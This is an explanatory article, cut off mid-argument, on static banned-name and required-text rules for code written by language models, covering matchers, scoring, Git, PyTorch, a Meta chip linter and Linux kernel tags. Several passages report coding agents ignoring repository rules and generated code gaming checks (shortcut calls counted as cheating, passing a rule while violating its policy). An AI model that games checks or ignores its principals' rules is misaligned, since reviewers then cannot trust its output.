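# Rule-based static checks on code written by language models

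## What banned-name and required-text rules are

A static check passes or fails code by a fixed test, without running it. The simplest static checks look for particular text. A *banned-name rule* fails code that contains a listed name, such as `strcpy`, a C function that copies a string without checking that the destination has room for it, or `eval`, which executes a string as code. A *required-text rule* fails code that lacks a listed string or construct, such as a licence notice at the top of the file or a call to an approved encryption routine. Programmers have applied such rules to one another's code for decades, and they now apply them to code written by language models.

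### Why a rule in a prompt is only a request

A language model that writes code from a prompt (a *generator*, from here on) produces it in tokens, fragments of a few characters each. At every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. For a prompt c and a program made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole program is

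P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The instruction "do not use strcpy" is part of the model's context. It shifts the probabilities, usually in the intended direction, but nothing in the generation procedure sets the probability of `strcpy` to zero, and small chances of using it add up. If a program has 50 places that need a string copy, and the model has an independent 1% chance of picking the banned function at each, it avoids the function in all 50 about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but that token may be the banned one.

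Developers who use coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on its own, tend to write their rules in a file that the agent loads at the start of a session, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) matched 621 versions of such files with 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 repositories, and used a language model to turn each checkable instruction into a small test script. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they almost never followed. There is little evidence on any single instruction, because the median instruction applied to three commits and about a quarter applied to exactly one, where the score can only be 0% or 100%.

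An agent may also never read the rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on repositories with written policies about AI contributions. Where the policy required disclosure, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 complied in 37% of runs and Codex with GPT-5.5 in 40%. Where it called for refusing the task or handing it off, none of the four agents complied in any run, though the samples were small, and 0 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate of up to 11.6%. The agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. In nearly all the others, the rule was not in the context, so it could not have affected the output.

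According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the model treats CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration". Developers who want to block an action regardless of what the model decides can use Anthropic's hooks, which are shell commands that the agent software runs at fixed moments, such as before each file edit. A hook can enforce a ban on `strcpy` by searching the proposed text for that name and cancelling the edit if it appears. If the ban is only written in CLAUDE.md, the model may not follow it.

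### Reading code instead of running it

The usual alternative to a static check is a test, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with what the programmer expected. A test shows how the program actually behaves, but only on those inputs, and it needs an environment in which the program can run. A static check takes little compute and covers every line it scans, including branches that no test reaches.

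Many questions about a program's behaviour cannot be answered in general from its text. In *Lint, a C Program Checker*, Johnson (1978) described the Bell Laboratories tool that gave later "linters" their name. He pointed out that deciding whether a program ever calls `exit` is equivalent to the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for all programs. As a compromise, lint assumes that any function the program mentions can be called, while a function it never mentions cannot be. Banned-name rules use the same shortcut. A rule against `strcpy` checks whether the name occurs, because it is much harder to determine whether a call will ever overflow a buffer.

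Both kinds of rule are predicates on a program x, that is, functions that return pass or fail. Write B for the list of banned patterns and R for the list of required ones, and let occurs(p, x) be true when the *matcher*, the procedure that looks for a pattern in characters, tokens, syntax or data flow, finds p in x. Then:

- the banned-name rule passes x if and only if occurs(p, x) is false for every p in B;
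- the required-text rule passes x if and only if occurs(p, x) is true for every p in R.

A stricter relative of the ban is the *allowlist*, which fails every name that is not on a list of permitted ones.

An empty file passes every banned-name rule. Voria and colleagues found similarly that their scripts tended to report compliance for commits that gave them nothing to check. They had to restrict each script to commits that touched a relevant kind of file, because the other commits would have inflated the compliance figures.

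The two predicates also behave differently on unfinished code. If the code written so far contains a banned name, nothing the generator adds can fix it; only deleting the name can. If a required string is missing, the generator may still write it, so a checker can't report a failure until the program ends. A checker that bans `strcpy` and reads characters as they arrive must see where the name ends. Otherwise it will also reject `strcpy_s`, a replacement that takes the size of the destination as an argument.

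### Lists of banned functions before language models

Lint already had something like a ban. Early C allowed programmers to write `a =- 1` for what is now `a -= 1`, and readers could mistake the old form for an assignment of minus one. The old operator was still legal, but lint flagged it, and Johnson said this was to get people to abandon it.

Microsoft built the best-known list of banned functions as part of the Security Development Lifecycle, its set of required security practices for developers. Howard (2011), in *Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) Banned Function Calls*, lists the functions in tables, with replacements for most of them. The list includes `strcpy` and also `strncpy`, a variant with a length limit that programmers often use instead. Howard objects that `strncpy` can leave a string without the zero byte that marks its end, and that it returns no error when the text does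 not fit. Whether a function is banned depends on how hard it is to call safely and whether a safe replacement exists. When Microsoft (2009) announced that it would add `memcpy`, which copies raw memory, it gave similar criteria: a record of causing vulnerabilities and "a viable alternative".

Developers had several ways to enforce such a list. Microsoft (2012) describes a header file, `banned.h`, that produces errors when a developer recompiles code containing a banned call. InfoQ (2009) gives a one-line equivalent for the GCC compiler, `#pragma GCC poison memcpy`, which makes the compiler reject any later use of the name `memcpy`.

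It is harder to say how much the lists helped. *Helping Embedded Developers Code More Securely* (Speers, 2019) cites a 2007 presentation as saying that removing banned calls accounted for 41% of the bugs Microsoft removed early in the development of Windows Vista. The figure is second-hand, and it may reflect how common the calls were more than how many an attacker could have exploited. Howard's own metric also measures how common the calls are. He recommends counting banned functions, with a target of zero in new code and a falling count in old code.

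The version-control system Git has a small and readable example. Its core is two kinds of line, shown here for `strcpy`:

```c
#define BANNED(func) sorry_##func##_is_a_banned_function
#define strcpy(x,y) BANNED(strcpy)
```

Before compilation, the C preprocessor replaces each macro with its definition, and `##` joins pieces of text. This turns the call `strcpy(path, arg)` into `sorry_strcpy_is_a_banned_function`, an undeclared identifier. The compiler stops with an error message that contains this identifier and the line of the original call. Initial Commit's *git banned.h* dates the first version to 26 July 2018, with `strcpy` as the first name. An early version in Git's repository has five names. In release 2.51.0, Git's *banned.h* has 14: eight string functions (`strcpy`, `strcat`, `strncpy`, `strncat`, `strtok`, `strtok_r`, `sprintf`, `vsprintf`) and six that convert or format times (`gmtime`,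 `localtime`, `ctime`, `ctime_r`, `asctime`, `asctime_r`). This list differs from Howard's tables in leaving out `memcpy` and including the time functions.

Jeff King, who wrote the patch, explains in the commit message, Git's *automatically ban strcpy()*, that the patch relies on the compiler because developers can forget to run a separate linter but have to compile their code. The check adds almost no work because the compiler already parses the code, and it avoids the false positives of a plain text search. King also names two drawbacks. The compiler only checks code that it compiles, so it misses calls in sections meant for another operating system. False positives are harder to switch off than in a linter that allows exceptions.

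The macro takes arguments, so it applies only where an opening parenthesis follows the name. It misses code that stores `strcpy` in a function pointer and calls it later. The macro also works only in files that include the header, which Git arranges through a common header, `git-compat-util.h`. Without that arrangement, the ban would depend on a required text, the `#include` line, and the compiler would not report banned calls in files that lacked it.

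Linters have far more rules than any list of banned C functions. In *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 1,551 rules in five Python linters. Nearly half concern best practice, a quarter concern style, and less than 10% concern wrong syntax or contradictory logic.

### The policy and the rule

A *policy* is what a developer wants, such as "no buffer overflows" or "every file states its licence". A *rule* is a fixed test written to enforce the policy, such as a ban on the name `strcpy`. Code can pass the rule and still violate the policy, or fail the rule without violating the policy.

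A rule can fail code that satisfies the policy. For example, copying a string with `strcpy` is safe if earlier code has already limited the string's length. King deliberately bans the function anyway, because a reviewer would still have to verify the limit by hand and the alternative has few drawbacks. A rule can also be stricter than the policy by accident. Microsoft's *Good News! strlen isn’t a banned API after all* describes a code reviewer who objected to `wcslen`, a function that measures the length of a string, because it appeared on the banned list. Under the list, it needed replacing only in critical code, such as programs that accept anonymous connections from the internet. The post's author knew of no way the function could cause a security bug and asked Howard, who said it wasn't banned.

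Code can also pass a rule and still violate the policy. Howard warns that replacing a banned call does not make code secure, because programmers can misuse the replacement too, most often by giving the wrong buffer size. An example in his paper contains a different error. He converts a function that copies one string and then appends another, using `strcpy_s` and `strcat_s`, with the line `if (!err) return err;` between the two calls. Since `strcpy_s` returns zero on success, the function exits whenever the copy works and never appends the second string. The converted code would still pass the rule because it contains no banned name. Required-text rules have the same problem, since a licence notice pasted from another project can satisfy the rule but state the wrong licence.

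### Scoring a rule against an oracle

Researchers need a second, independent judgement of each program to find out how far a rule and a policy diverge. They call the source of that judgement an *oracle*. For correctness, it is usually a set of unit tests, which are small tests of individual functions. For security, it may be a live exploit, which is an actual attack on the running program. Researchers treat the oracle's result as the truth by convention, although tests miss some inputs and a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others.

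An *alert* is one reported violation, tied to a line of code. Microsoft's code analysis, for example, issues a "Banned API Usage" alert on a line that copies a string of unknown length into a 100-character buffer with `strcpy`. A program may collect several alerts, so it matters whether a study counts alerts or programs. Counting programs, let TP be the number of flagged programs that the oracle finds bad, FP the number of flagged programs that it finds good, and FN the number of bad programs that the rule passes. Then

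precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged programs that are really bad, and recall is the share of bad programs that the rule flags. Take 100 generated C programs and a ban on `strcpy`, with invented numbers:

| | Overflows | Does not overflow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Passed | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

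Precision is 15/30, or 50%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. Keeping only the passing programs lowers the share that overflow from 20% to about 7% (5 of 70), but it also discards 15 sound programs.

Johnson described precision without using the word. He wrote that messages saying something "might be a bug" are easy to generate but acceptable only in proportion to the real bugs they uncover. If they uncover too few, they lose credibility and obscure the more important messages. He reported that lint's message about functions that return a value on some paths but not on others had exposed some potentially serious bugs, but also produced a substantial part of the tool's noise.

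Security studies usually sort their alerts by *CWE class*. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public, numbered catalogue of types of software flaw, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Each entry describes a type of mistake rather than a flaw in a specific product. CWE-120, for instance, covers copying data into a buffer without checking its size. Whoever writes a rule chooses the class for its alerts, and the choice may not be the one a reader would expect. CodeAnt AI's *microsoft-banned-list-strcpy*, a commercial rule against `strcpy`, is labelled CWE-477, "Use of Obsolete Function", so a count of buffer overflows by CWE number would miss its alerts. The rule's confidence rating is low.

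### Where a rule can act

The same rule can be applied to generated code at several stages. Developers can check finished code against it, as a compiler or a hook does, and reject what fails. They can build it into decoding, the step that picks each token, so that the model cannot emit a violation (*constrained decoding*). They can also send the alerts back to the model and ask for a repair. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists this static-analysis feedback separately from feedback that comes from running the code. A laboratory can make the verdict part of the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers can count violations across models and publish the result as a benchmark score. Unlike a filter, a reward changes the model, making it more likely to write whatever passes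 the rule, including code like Howard's example.

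## What a rule matches: characters, syntax or data flow

The results of a rule that bans `eval` in Python depend on how the matcher analyzes the code. A matcher can treat the file as a string of characters, a sequence of tokens or a syntax tree. It can also work out which function each name refers to, or follow values as they move through the program. Each of these methods takes more analysis than the one before and usually removes some false alarms. It can still miss calls, sometimes including ones that a plain text search would find.

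### Five kinds of matcher

The simplest matcher is a text search, such as the Unix program grep. It takes a fixed string or a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes a set of strings, and reports every place where the pattern fits. pre-commit's *pygrep-hooks* (2018) is a collection of such checks for code that a developer is about to commit, including one for `eval`. Text search works in any language, and also on code that doesn't parse, which is useful when a model stops halfway through a function. But it ignores the structure of the code, so a search for `eval` also reports the word `retrieval`. The regular expression `\beval\(`, which requires a word boundary before the name and a parenthesis after it, excludes `retrieval` but still reports a comment that mentions `eval()`.

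Text search also misses calls that spell the name differently. Data Theorem's *Introducing Alfred* (2018), which presents a tool for banning Python functions, uses `json.dumps` as its example. A search for `json.dumps` misses calls written as `j.dumps` after `import json as j`, or as `dumps` after `from json import dumps`.

A token matcher first splits the code into the units that a compiler works with: identifiers, numbers, strings and operators. (A language model's tokens are different and can split a name in two.) It discards comments and treats a quoted string as a single unit. The directive `#pragma GCC poison` works at this level. Since GCC applies it wherever the identifier appears, a ban on `printf` would also reject a harmless structure field of that name. The directive also has a deliberate gap, since a macro defined before the ban can still expand to the banned name without an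 error. LLVM's *pragma_poison.c*, a test file for the Clang compiler's version of the directive, contains such a macro.

A parser then arranges the tokens into a *syntax tree*, in which each node stands for a construct such as a call or an import. A rule on this tree can match calls to the bare name `eval` without matching `model.eval()`, where the function is an attribute of `model` and therefore a different kind of node. Bandit, a security analyzer for Python, assigns each of its ban lists to a node type, such as calls or imports, according to OpenStack's *Bandit Blacklist Plugins*.

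Some entries in Bandit's *blacklist calls* are full names like `Crypto.Cipher.DES.new`, which programmers seldom write out. To match them, Bandit reads the file's imports and translates short forms such as `DES.new` back into full names, a process called *name resolution*. Semgrep, an analyzer whose patterns look like code with gaps in it, does the same. In *Basics tutorial*, a set of notes by the Semgrep user th1nyunb0y, the pattern `logging.info(...)` finds `lg.info(...)` in a file that imports `logging` as `lg`. Semgrep also works out constant values. In its own comparison with grep, a search for `2` matches `x = 1; y = x + 1`.

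*Data-flow analysis* goes further and follows values, including functions, through assignments, arguments and return values. CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, converts a codebase into a database and runs queries on it. CodeQL's *Using API graphs in Python* describes a graph that starts at a library's import and leads to the places where the code uses the library. A query can also start from a built-in function such as `eval`, using a predicate listed in qtil's *Module API*. CodeQL can follow steps within a single function and steps from one function to another.

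An analyzer can follow the argument of `eval` in the same way. In Semgrep, a *taint rule* specifies sources of untrusted data, sinks that such data must not reach, and sanitizers that make it safe. With web requests as the source and `eval` as the sink, the rule comes much closer to the developer's worry that outsiders will run their own code. However, the rule depends on how far the analyzer can follow the data. Only the proprietary version of Semgrep follows data between files, and Semgrep warns that the free Community Edition "will miss many true positives" because its analysis has a narrower scope. mckirk (2025) posted a short Python program in which one of CodeQL's older analyses also failed to connect some calls to the functions they ran, and a maintainer replied that CodeQL no longer really supported that analysis.

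For a simple ban, running time is rarely a good reason to stay with text search. Yang and colleagues timed five Python linters on 1,000 GitHub projects, with a single rule, with the default rules and with every rule switched on. Ruff took between 5.1 milliseconds and about a second, while Pylint took between 110.6 milliseconds and more than 1,000 seconds. Both tools parse the code, so the implementation and the choice of rules can affect running time more than whether the tool builds a syntax tree. Ruff once had a rule derived from the text-based `eval` check in pygrep-hooks. According to Astral's *eval (PGH001)*, Ruff's developers removed the rule because it was identical to one taken from a Bandit-based linter.

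### One ban on eval, four programs

Suppose `s` is text from an untrusted user. Calling `eval(s)` violates the policy, and so does storing `eval` in the variable `run` and calling `run(s)`. A comment that mentions `eval()` is harmless, as is the PyTorch call `model.eval()`, which switches a neural network from training to evaluation.

| Matcher and rule | `eval(s)` | `# avoid eval() here` | `model.eval()` | `run = eval; run(s)` |
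|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: `eval` | reported | **false alarm** | **false alarm** | reported |
| Text: `\beval\(` | reported | **false alarm** | **false alarm** | **miss** |
| Token: the identifier `eval` | reported | passed | **false alarm** | reported |
| Syntax tree: a call to the name `eval` | reported | passed | passed | **miss** |
| Resolved name: any reference to the built-in | reported | passed | passed | reported |
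| Data flow: any call that the built-in reaches | reported | passed | passed | reported |

The false alarms disappear as you go down the table, but the misses in the last column don't follow the same order. The crudest search reports the aliased call because the word `eval` appears in the assignment. The rules that match only calls miss it because the name and the parenthesis are in different statements. Git's macro misses a `strcpy` stored in a function pointer for the same reason.

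grep covers the two text rows. Bandit's entry for `eval` belongs in the syntax-tree row, and so does Semgrep's *python.lang.security.audit.eval-detected.eval-detected*, a published rule with the pattern `eval(...)`. The Semgrep rule exempts constant strings, so it would pass `eval("1 + 1")`. CodeQL can reach the last row, provided that someone writes the query.

A rule can also catch an alias without following the value, by banning any reference to the function, whether or not the code calls it. Astral's *suspicious-eval-usage (S307)*, the surviving Ruff rule, reports calls to the built-in `eval()` and, in Ruff's preview mode, other references to it. In that mode it catches `run = eval` at the assignment, without tracking where `run` goes. It also reports code that mentions `eval` but never runs it, such as a table of built-in functions for an editor's autocomplete.

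JavaScript linters differ in how they treat a function parameter called `eval`. ESLint's *no-eval* reports a call to such a parameter, because a caller might pass in the real `eval`. Biome's *noGlobalEval* accepts the same code, because the name no longer refers to the global function. ESLint's choice leads to more false alarms and Biome's to more misses, and it's hard to tell which is better without knowing how often people pass `eval` as an argument. Both linters document that they miss `foo.eval(...)` when the variable `foo` holds the global object. The *no-eval* rule in frontend-security, a third-party ESLint plug-in, lists even the simple alias as a known miss.

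*Dynamic lookup* is even harder to catch. In Python, `getattr(builtins, "eval")(s)` fetches the function by a name held in a string. The plain search for `eval` still reports this line, but the token and syntax-tree rules miss it because the name is now inside a quoted string. A resolver also misses it unless it is built to handle `getattr`. If the program assembles the name from `"ev" + "al"`, the plain search fails too, though an analyzer that computes constants might join the strings and find it. If the program reads the name from a file at run time, the name isn't in the code for a static matcher to find. Banning `getattr` as well would flag many harmless uses in ordinary Python code. No matcher can settle every case of this kind, because of the halting problem.

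### Required text in the wrong place

A ban that matches a comment raises a false alarm, but a required-text rule that matches a comment lets bad code pass.

For example, a program might need to call `verify_signature(update)`, which raises an exception if the signature is wrong, before `install(update)`. In one version, the required call appears only in a comment. In another, it appears in a helper function that nothing calls, and the main program installs the update without verifying it. A correct version makes the call right before installing the update.

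| Matcher and rule | Only in a comment | In a function never called | Right before `install` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: the string occurs | **miss** | **miss** | passed |
| Token: the identifier occurs | reported | **miss** | passed |
| Syntax tree: a call occurs | reported | **miss** | passed |
| Resolved name: a call to the right function occurs | reported | **miss** | passed |
| Flow: such a call comes before every `install` | reported | reported | passed |

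Only the last rule deals with the unused helper. It needs the order in which statements can run (*control flow*). To be thorough, it also needs data flow, because the program could verify one update and install another. Aliasing is a problem here too, because it can cause false alarms. If the correct version stored `verify_signature` in a variable and called it through that variable, the syntax-tree rule would report a missing check.

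A syntax-tree rule can get a similar result without flow analysis if it requires the call to be the statement immediately before each `install`. It then rejects the version with the unused helper, but it also rejects programs that verify the update a few lines earlier.

### PyTorch's check after each kernel launch

The developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, took this approach for their GPU code. A *kernel* is a function that runs on a graphics chip. In CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, a program launches one with triple angle brackets, as in `kernel<<<blocks, threads>>>(arguments);`. The launch returns no value. If it fails, CUDA records an error, which the program has to fetch by calling `cudaGetLastError`. *Ensure kernel launches are checked*, the message of the commit that introduced the rule, warns that without this call CUDA fails silently and returns garbage, which can affect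 later computations.

Until then, developers had placed the error check somewhere below the launch. According to the commit message, a distant check makes debugging difficult, and neither people nor static analyzers can easily tell whether a launch has one. The developers therefore defined a macro with a distinctive name, now `C10_CUDA_KERNEL_LAUNCH_CHECK()`, and required it immediately after each launch. In effect, they changed their coding convention so that a simple matcher could enforce it. The old form of the check appeared 104 times in the codebase, while the new test found 1,467 launches without a check next to them. The developers looked through the results and judged that few were false positives.

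PyTorch's *check_kernel_launches.py*, the script that applies the rule, uses text patterns. In a comment, its developers concede that "without using a C++ AST we can't 100% detect kernel launches" (an AST is a syntax tree). In PyTorch 2.6.0 the script works in three steps:

1. A regular expression finds `<<<`, then any characters except `>`, then `>>>` and an opening parenthesis.
2. A loop counts opening and closing parentheses to find the end of the arguments.
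3. A second regular expression looks at the text after the launch's semicolon, and the script reports the launch if another semicolon or a closing brace comes before the macro.

Step 2 needs the counting because the arguments can include a lambda, a small function written inline, that contains semicolons. An earlier version of PyTorch's *check_kernel_launches.py* used a single regular expression that could not match past a semicolon, so it would have stopped partway through such a launch and reported it even when the check was present.

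The newer patterns still make mistakes that a syntax tree would prevent:

- If a developer comments out the check right after a launch, the launch passes, because step 3 accepts any text before the macro's name that contains no semicolon or closing brace. The earlier version was stricter here and would have reported it.
- For the same reason, `if (debug) C10_CUDA_KERNEL_LAUNCH_CHECK();` passes, although the check runs only in debug mode.
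- A commented-out launch produces a false alarm unless the macro follows it.
- A launch such as `<<<config->blocks, 256>>>` escapes the script entirely, because the arrow contains a `>`.

PyTorch's developers probably have little reason to write any of these on purpose, but a generator that keeps revising its code until the script passes could write one by accident.

The rule is also stricter than the policy. PyTorch's *test_kernel_launch_checks.py*, which tests the script, includes a case where an unrelated statement sits between a launch and the macro that follows it, and the test passes only if the script reports a violation. The late check would in most cases still catch a failed launch, but the violation is easy to fix by moving one line. The 2.6.0 pattern also requires the exact macro name, so it wouldn't match the macro documented in PyTorch's *Define STD_CUDA_KERNEL_LAUNCH_CHECK*,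 which, judging by its name, does the same job.

A better matcher would not have solved every problem with this rule. The test only printed warnings until PyTorch's *Enforce kernel launch checks* made it binding. Even then, unchecked launches could get into the codebase. PyTorch's *Make launch check exit code depend on results* fixed this by making the script return an error code when it found a violation, so that the software running it could detect the failure.

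Qt's *CUDA-1.4*, a rule for a commercial analyzer, checks the same policy with a stronger matcher. It works on an intermediate representation, a form into which tools translate source code before analysing it. The rule requires the program to call `cudaGetLastError` and examine the result before its next CUDA call, but allows unrelated statements in between.

### Ban lists, allowlists and the linter for Meta's chips

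An allowlist *fails closed*, meaning that it rejects any name its author overlooked, whereas a ban list lets such a name through. Let N(x) be the set of names that the matcher extracts from a program x, and let A be the set of permitted names. The allowlist passes x if and only if N(x) ⊆ A.

*Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a linter that uses both kinds of list. The linter is part of TritorX, a system in which language models write code for MTIA, Meta's own AI chips. For each PyTorch operation, the model writes one or more kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for accelerator chips, and a *wrapper*, a Python function that prepares the data and launches the kernels. The linter has to keep out Triton functions that don't exist on MTIA and stop the wrapper from calling an existing PyTorch operation in place of a new kernel, which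 the researchers count as cheating.

The linter parses the Python code into a syntax tree and combines this with regular expressions. Its main rules are:

- From Triton's module `tl`, code may use only the functions on a list of more than 200.
- From PyTorch's module `torch`, it may use only functions that allocate or reshape tensors, the arrays of numbers on which PyTorch works.
- `tl` may appear only inside functions whose names match the regular expression `^kernel.*`, so never in the wrapper.
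- The tensor methods `cpu` and `cuda`, which move data to another device, are on a ban list.
- So are `eval`, `exec` and `compile`, which could run forbidden code from a string.

Combining the syntax tree with a regular expression is useful for the scope rule because the tree gives the function in which each use of `tl` occurs, and the regular expression only has to test that function's name. The linter also forbids import statements, mainly so that the code fits the surrounding software, but this also blocks renamed imports, which a search for `json.dumps` would miss.

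In one example from the paper, a model had to write a kernel for the function log(1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)) and used `tl.log1p`, which computes log(1 + x). The linter rejected it because `tl.log1p` wasn't on the allowlist, and the model switched to `tl.log(1 + ...)`. A ban list would have caught the error only if someone had thought to include `tl.log1p`. The allowlist excludes a function whether it is missing from the chip's software, misspelt or invented by the model.

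The allowlist makes the linter reject some valid code. A wrapper may not use another PyTorch operation, even when TritorX has already produced a working MTIA version of it. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that allowing such calls would be more efficient and possibly faster. But the list would then depend on which operations were finished, and the system would have to prevent two operations from each relying on the other. TritorX could also no longer generate every operation independently and in parallel. An allowlist suits a chip with a known set of functions much better than a large application, where every new helper function would need an entry.

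Hammond and colleagues tested the linter's contribution by running TritorX without it on 568 operations, counting an operation as covered if its code passed every test. Coverage fell from 55.3% to 48.9% (about 36 operations) with the model CWM and from 72.0% to 68.7% (about 19) with GPT-OSS. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the allowlists because it removed every rule at once, along with the linter's error messages to the model. Results also vary enough between runs that combining two runs with CWM raised coverage from 55% to 64%. If some of the code accepted without the linter used forbidden shortcuts, the real difference would be larger than measured.

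An allowlist also rejects unlisted names only if its matcher extracts them. The paper prints a generated wrapper for a loss function that ends with `output.sum()` or `output.mean()`, depending on an argument. Calling `torch.sum(output)` instead of `output.sum()` would break the rule that limits `torch` to allocating and reshaping. But `output.sum()` doesn't contain the name `torch`, so the linter would need type information showing that `output` is a tensor to apply that rule. The configuration shown in the paper has only a ban list for tensor methods, containing `cpu` and `cuda`, so `sum` and `mean` pass.

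## When the text is the requirement and when it stands for something else

A better matcher finds the listed text more reliably, but how much that helps depends on how the text relates to the policy. Sometimes the policy requires the text itself. If a project requires a licence line in every source file, finding the line confirms that the file complies. In other cases the text stands in for behaviour, as `strcpy` does in a rule meant to prevent buffer overflows.

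You can tell whether a rule checks the requirement itself or a stand-in for it by imagining code that passes the rule but is as bad as possible in every other way, and asking whether that code meets the policy. If the policy is that every file must have the right licence line, a file with that line meets it however bad the rest of the code is. A ban on `strcpy` is only a stand-in for a policy against buffer overflows, because a program can pass it and still overflow a buffer in every function.

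### Licence lines

Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel licensing rules* require an SPDX identifier in every source file. SPDX (Software Package Data Exchange) is a standard list of short names for licences. In a C file the line looks like this:

```c
// SPDX-License-Identifier: GPL-2.0
```

The licence identifier goes on the first line that can hold a comment, which in a script is usually the second, after the line that names the interpreter. Developers can join identifiers with `OR` if the user may choose between licences, or with `AND` if the terms of both apply. Developers more commonly paste a paragraph of licence text at the top of each file, but typing errors and differences in formatting make such paragraphs hard for tools to validate. A fixed one-line format makes the requirement simple enough for a text matcher to check, much as PyTorch's distinctive macro did for kernel launches.

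A licence line that names the wrong licence is a harder case, and the answer depends on what is wrong with it:

- **`GPL-20`** is a typing error. Every identifier the kernel permits has a corresponding file in its `LICENSES` directory, so that tools such as the script `checkpatch.pl` can verify the line. A checker can reject `GPL-20` because there is no entry for it.
- **`MPL-1.1`**, the Mozilla Public License, does have an entry, but the usage note there begins "Do NOT use". The licence is incompatible with version 2 of the GPL, so developers may only use it alongside a compatible one, joined by `OR`. A checker that only looked for the entry would accept `MPL-1.1` on its own. A slightly better rule would reject it, since the mistake is visible in the line.
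- **`MIT`** is a preferred licence in the kernel. Suppose someone puts it on code copied from a project that released the code only under the GPL. The line is valid, permitted and in the right place, but it is false. A reviewer can only discover this by finding out where the code came from.

The policy "every file states its licence" contains two requirements. Each file must have a well-formed line naming a permitted licence, which is a requirement on the text itself. The line must also be true, and here the text stands for a fact about the code's origin. A model that receives an alert about a missing line can satisfy the rule by writing `MIT`, even if that is the wrong licence.

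Loadable kernel modules also need a `MODULE_LICENSE()` tag, which the module loader and other tools use to determine whether a module is free software or proprietary. The value `"GPL"` does not distinguish between version 2 only and version 2 or later, so a checker should not accept the tag in place of the SPDX line.

### The kernel's AI disclosure tag

The kernel's developers also ask contributors to disclose the use of AI. The current wording in Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* gives the format as

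`Assisted-by: LLM [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

where the optional tools are specialised analyzers such as `coccinelle`. The format was different when the policy first appeared. In the version for Linux 7.0, Linux kernel documentation asked for `AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION` where `LLM` now stands. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed the change in July because naming models gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and added little useful information.

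The kernel's own checker had trouble with both formats. Levin (2026), in *[PATCH] checkpatch*, reported that `checkpatch.pl` raised two complaints about the tag that the documentation asked for. The script didn't recognise `Assisted-by`, and it expected an email address after it. Wentland (2026), in *[PATCH v2] scripts/checkpatch*, proposed testing the rest of the line against this regular expression:

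`^[^:]+:\S+(\s+\S+)*$`

The pattern requires some text, a colon and at least one more character that isn't a space. Wentland's list of tags that pass includes `FOO:BAR.baz`, which doesn't name a real agent or model. The pattern would also reject the current format, because `LLM` has no colon after it. During the July discussion of the format change, Layton (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation* asked for a fix because `checkpatch.pl` complained about the new format. So even when the text is the requirement, a rule can be wrong because the policy has changed and nobody has updated the rule.

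The tag is also meant to help reviewers. Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, an earlier draft of his patch, described it as a "careful review" signal for reviewers who want to look more closely at AI-assisted work. It can only do this if contributors add it when they should. A required-text rule can test the form of a tag that is there, but it can't find the patches that wrongly omit one, because a patch written by hand is correct without it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin, who drafted the policy, promised to put it in writing but didn't commit to enforcing it.

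The ban on AI agents adding a `Signed-off-by` line is even harder to check. A contributor adds that line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, which only humans can legally do, according to Linux kernel documentation. The requirement concerns who added the line, and the text doesn't show that because an agent could write exactly the same characters as the human submitter.

### Two programs with a 16-byte buffer

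The ban on `strcpy` stands in for behaviour, and it can go wrong in both directions. A C string ends with a zero byte, so a 16-byte buffer has room for 15 characters and the terminator. This program checks the length first:

```c
char buf[16];
if (strlen(name) < sizeof buf)
    strcpy(buf, name);
```

The copy happens only if `name` has at most 15 characters, so `strcpy` writes at most 16 bytes. The copy can't overflow as long as `name` is a null-terminated string and no other part of the program changes it between the two lines, but the program still fails the rule.

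The next program contains no `strcpy`:

```c
char buf[16];
strncpy(buf, name, 16);
printf("%s\n", buf);
```

If `name` has 20 characters, `strncpy` copies only the first 16. It writes nothing outside the buffer but leaves no room for a zero byte. `printf` then reads past the end of `buf` until it reaches a zero, and may print the contents of neighbouring memory. The problem starts at 16 characters, so a test with ordinary short names would miss it.

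Whether this program violates the policy depends on the policy's wording. These lines comply if it forbids only writing outside a buffer, but the `printf` call violates it if it forbids any access outside a buffer. Adding `buf[15] = '\0';` before `printf` makes the program comply under either wording, but it cuts the name to 15 characters, which may be a different bug.

Git and Microsoft put `strncpy` on their lists too, which catches the second program. But a longer list doesn't settle the matter, because a programmer or a model can write the copy by hand:

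```c
for (int i = 0; (buf[i] = name[i]) != '\0'; i++)
    ;
```

This loop does what `strcpy` does without calling any function. With a 20-character name it writes 21 bytes, five of them past the end of the buffer.

Computer scientists call a rule *sound* for a policy if every program it passes satisfies the policy, so it has no misses. They call it *complete* if it passes every program that satisfies the policy, so it has no false alarms. A rule that fails every program is sound, and a rule that passes every program is complete. The ban on `strcpy` is neither sound nor complete. A rule that was both would have perfect precision and recall on any set of programs, whereas measured precision and recall describe only the programs in one sample.

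### What Rice's theorem rules out

One could hope for a cleverer rule that is both sound and complete. There is a standard argument that no such rule exists for a policy about behaviour:

1. The policy concerns what a program does when it runs.
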